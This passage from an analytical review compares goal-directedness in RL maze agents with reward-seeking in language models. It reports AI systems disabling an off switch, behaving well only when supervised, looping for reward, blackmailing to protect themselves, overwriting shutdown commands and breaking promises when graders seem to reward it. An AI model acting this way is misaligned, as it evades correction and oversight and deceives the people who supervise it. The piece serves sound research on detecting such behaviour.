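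By this standard, the maze results fit triggered responses better. The successful edits change where the cheese seems to be, and they work less well far from the route to the corner. But the response is much more sophisticated than stepping towards anything yellow, because the network's ability to find routes is fairly general, unlike its choice of target. After a change to one activation, it can find its way through an unfamiliar maze to a spot where there is no cheese.

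### An agent with several targets

An agent that has learned to seek several things allows a stronger test. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, a 2026 summary of a master's thesis, extends the maze work to Heist, a game in which the agent collects up to three keys to unlock the way to a gem. When a level has all three, the agent must take the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The author trained a smaller network on this game and tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and with each key and the gem in a different arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. The author varied the objects' positions, so the agent was not following a memorised route. The blue key had become a persistent target, although the agent could just have been reacting to the sight of it.

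In the network's first layer, some channels each detected a single kind of object, such as blue keys. In later layers, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Since the objects moved, these edits must have changed which object the agent pursued, not just where it went.

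This looks like a stored choice of target, but adding to the activations may instead make the network respond as though the blue key had already gone. Activations in that layer normally rise as the agent collects keys, and the agent learned to go for the green key at that stage. The author also had to find the right amounts by trial and error, and warns that the edits may not work the way the network normally chooses a target.

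Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found this concern justified in two language models. Activation changes as large as those that occur naturally had almost no effect on the answers. The changes that worked were 26 and 77 times as large, and the researchers conclude that a successful edit need not recreate the network's usual activations. Mini and colleagues had likewise tuned the strength of their edits to get the largest effect. One Heist experiment is less open to this objection because it set activations to zero, which is within their normal range. Doing this for three arms of the maze sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. But this edit too changes which places seem worth visiting, and doesn't isolate a stored choice of object.

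*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* proposes an experiment that would distinguish the two views more clearly. The author trained small agents to fetch blue keys and purple keys in alternating periods, and hopes to edit one so that it fetches yellow keys, a goal it never trained on. If this worked, it would be hard to argue that the edit had only strengthened an old response, especially if the same edit worked in every layout. A failed edit would be weaker evidence, since the author might have changed the wrong part of the network.

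The post reports only the training stage. Agents did well on both colours by the end of each period, although at the start of training they needed more than one period to learn either. The author takes this as a sign of a separate goal component that training can switch quickly. It could also mean that the agents kept their skill at moving around and relearned a few weights each time. Similarly, copying a small set of weights was enough to change what the Craftax agent pursued.

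## Whether the findings carry over to language models

Writers on AI safety cite agents in mazes and games as evidence about much more capable systems, most of which are now language models. A language model first learns to predict human text, and its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers can test the analogy with small agents by putting language models into the same mazes and games, or by measuring how reinforcement learning affects the goals of large models.

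### Misreading the off switch

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four language models on them without further training: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible actions, but did not explain the goal, the reward or the dangers.

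In the off-switch world, where A2C had learned to disable the interruption, Qwen3-Thinking averaged 41.3 on the hidden safety score, close to the maximum, and −1.6 on the reward. An agent that always takes the direct route should score similarly, with 42 on safety and, in episodes of only 50 steps, an average reward of about −4. In its written reasoning, the model described the interruption tile as an item to collect, and after the tile had stopped it, it wrote that the item "must have been picked up". Its high safety score therefore did not reflect a deliberate choice to accept interruption.

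Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the layout and mechanics of the same world to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got a different result. Given only a general instruction to reach the target efficiently, Claude took the longer route through the button. A2C had needed a million training steps to learn this, whereas Claude could presumably work it out from the description.

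Gallego then let Claude revise its own instructions after every three episodes. Claude kept pressing the button when its only feedback was the reward, but took the direct route in all three runs when a warning marked each unsafe step. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes models less safe. In the most striking example, a boat race, Claude at first went round the track correctly but ended up going the wrong way in two of three runs. Its median reward was −5, compared with 10 without reflection, so this was at best a failed attempt at reward hacking.

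### What training on reward added

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal crosses a punishment tile. Crossing it costs 30 points of reward if a supervisor is present, as happens in half the episodes, and nothing otherwise. The hidden safety score always deducts the 30 points. Gallego gives scores of 41 for the detour and 47 for the shortcut before any penalty, which makes it possible to work out what different policies would earn on average:

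| Policy or model | Reward | Hidden safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini, without training | 28 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | About 40 | About 25 |

GPT-5-mini's scores are close to those of a policy that always takes the shortcut, even though the shortcut earns less reward than the detour. A model with no information about the penalty would behave the same way if it headed for the goal, so these scores alone don't show that GPT-5-mini is gaming the specification, which is how Çağatan and Zhao describe the untrained models.

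The trained 7-billion-parameter model seems to have done much the same. Its scores make sense only if it usually avoided the tile when supervised and crossed it when unsupervised, assuming the supervisor was present in about half of the test episodes. This policy earns the most reward and resembles the one that Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategy found, which behaved well only in simulation. The result is tentative because the researchers lacked the resources to train the model until its scores settled.

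The researchers attribute the low safety scores to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find the shortcut at once, so they never try the safe route. The researchers tried crediting individual steps more precisely, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its recent moves and rewarding varied output, but none of this helped. However, poor exploration cannot be the whole problem. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns 47 and the safe route earns 41, so a model that had tried both would still learn to take the shortcut.

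Exploration is a better explanation in the boat race, where the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow, which earned them a reward of about 22 per episode and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-Thinking completed laps without any training and earned a reward of 24, with a hidden score of 48. The loop earned slightly less reward than the laps, unlike in CoastRunners. During training, the model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and those that earn more reward than the group's average are reinforced. If every attempt uses the loop, there are no laps to reinforce.

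### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes a close counterpart to the Keys and Chests test. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

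Of the moves that did not follow a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. This is weaker evidence of attraction to the key than it may seem, because such moves made up only about 3% of the total, and on an open grid about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. In another layout with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the key on it 67% of the time. Working out how much of this was due to the key would require knowing how often the model took the same route when the key was absent.

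The Keys and Chests agents had earned reward by fetching keys. GPT-OSS-20B had not trained on these grids, and the researchers suggest that it associated keys with progress in games. If so, the two kinds of agent pursued useless keys for different reasons, and the maze results provide little evidence about how often a language model will do this or how to prevent it.

The evidence from inside the network is also weaker than in the maze and Sokoban agents. A small neural network trained as a probe identified the contents of up to 76% of squares, while a linear probe identified only 39% in the same grids. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. But a wrong move can easily be right on an inaccurate map by chance.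 Overall, about 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid, compared with 82.5% for the decoded one.

The researchers could change the model's moves only by replacing activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. By contrast, Mini and colleagues could often redirect their maze agent by changing one activation.

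### Testing whether a model seeks its grader's approval

Large models often train on tasks where a grader, such as another model or a program, scores their answers. They might learn to do the task as intended, or to do whatever they believe the grader rewards. These aims require the same behaviour whenever the grader is right, as the two goals in CoinRun did until researchers moved the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told these aims apart in a language model by changing what it believed about its grader.

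They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second read the reverse. The measure, called the grader gap, is

Grader gap = (share of comprehensions from the first copy) − (share from the second)

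If a model uses comprehensions 70% of the time in the first copy and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap. A model with only a general preference for comprehensions uses them equally often in both copies, so its gap is zero.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer, the gap stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

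The effect also appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a task it could not complete without that tool. The late version's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more than the early version's did.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark's team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model favored the authority it was trained to please.

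An agent in a maze could not have shown this effect. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that the CoastRunners boat was reward hacking but not seeking reward in this sense, because it had no concept of what was rewarding it. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, also describes the opposite case, in which a model seeks reward without hacking it. The model may refuse to cheat on a programming test only because it expects the grader to notice, and may stop behaving well when it believes nobody is checking.

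The measure cannot show why a model seeks approval. The model may want approval for its own sake or to keep some other goal from being changed, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both cases in their definition. The same question arose about the agents that collected spare keys. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

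It is also unclear how common the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find the effect. One o3 run and a failed replication do not establish that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, though Meinke writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

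### When variety favours the wrong goal

Varied training levels helped CoinRun agents learn the intended goal, but variety may also encourage language models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework to describe which traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

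A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training lasts 1,000 episodes, divided equally among several kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which starts with a weight of 1 and works nowhere else. The general strategy of working out what the grader wants starts with a weight of only 0.01 but works everywhere. If a strategy's weight doubles for every 100 episodes in which it works, the final weights are:

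| Kinds of task | Weight of each trick | Weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |

The trick remains 100 times as strong as the general strategy when there is one kind of task, but with ten kinds the general strategy is five times as strong as any trick, because it gets practice in every episode. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant.

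The calculation assumes that a rare strategy gets as much practice as a common one, but a model that seldom tries a strategy has few chances to earn reward with it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls one such effect "rich-get-richer", and it may explain why the gridworld models settled so quickly on the first strategy that worked. What a language model has learned from text affects which strategies it tries, and therefore which ones reward can strengthen.

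Varying the coin's position worked in CoinRun because the end of the level stopped predicting reward. Developers of language models can add tasks in which a particular trick fails, but a model that gives the grader what it rewards will earn reward in every training task, because the grader issues the reward. Minimax regret training would not solve this either, since a perfect reward-seeker has zero regret in every task.

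### Training near the test and far from it

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far alignment training carries over. They gave a model fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, protect itself by blackmailing somebody. Training the model to behave well in similar dilemmas made it misbehave less in the test dilemmas, but its results on separate audits did not improve.

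This resembles the maze agents that kept relying on the corner when their training mazes varied the cheese's position only slightly. Training examples close to the test allow a model to learn a narrow rule that works only in similar cases. Using such examples also made the test less useful to Anthropic, since a model could pass it while remaining misaligned in other situations.

Explanations worked better than examples alone. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding the ethical reasoning behind them reduced it to 3%. Three million tokens (word fragments) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of material resembling the test.

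Anthropic also found that documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, improved alignment in situations unlike those in training. Stories about AI systems behaving admirably had the same effect. No comparable training is possible for a CoinRun agent because it cannot read text.

Reward can produce broad changes in language models too. OpenAI reports that rewarding models for beneficial behaviour improved their alignment outside the training domains. It contrasts this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated settings. Brown and Young's maze agents carried preferences from one object to another, but only based on colour and shape. A language model already has concepts such as honesty and harm, so training on a few cases can improve or worsen its behaviour in many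 others.

### Role-play and conflicting instructions

A language model can also be told its goal. Çağatan and Zhao instructed Qwen3-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, and its average hidden score rose from −9 to 22. This was still less than half of what Qwen3-Thinking scored without the instruction, so stating the goal clearly did not ensure that the model achieved it. But the improvement shows that unintended behaviour may come from a vague prompt, which is never the cause in a maze agent.

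*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers often overlook such explanations when they claim that language models scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend). It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Enthusiastic researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Interest collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unintentionally prompting it.

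Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated language. In one study, for example, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models in such experiments often have conflicting instructions to finish the task and to stop. A model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and no one would be alarmed.

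They also describe language models as role-players. Human writing is full of schemes to deceive people and gain power, and an elaborate story about a threatened AI system may lead a model to continue it in the expected way. Anthropic's success with stories about admirable AI systems makes this more plausible, because it shows that fiction can influence how a model acts.

The A2C agent was not trained on text, so it cannot have been imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off when it pressed the button. Its behaviour shows that reward alone can teach an agent to avoid interruption. But a language model is trained on such stories as well as on reward, so this result does not show that reward is the cause when a language model avoids interruption.

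Summerfield and colleagues cite goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking in reinforcement learning as reasons to think that scheming is possible, and ask for experiments with proper controls. Højmark and colleagues' study largely meets this request. The documents used in the study could have prompted a kind of role-play, but the early and late versions of o3 read the same kind of documents, so role-play alone would not explain why the later versions sided more with the grader.

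The same standard should apply to good behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao read Qwen3-Thinking's reasoning and found that its near-perfect safety score in the off-switch world did not seem to reflect a willingness to be interrupted. An experimenter could have tested this without relying on what the model wrote, by stating in the prompt what the tile and the button do and checking whether the model still walked straight ahead.
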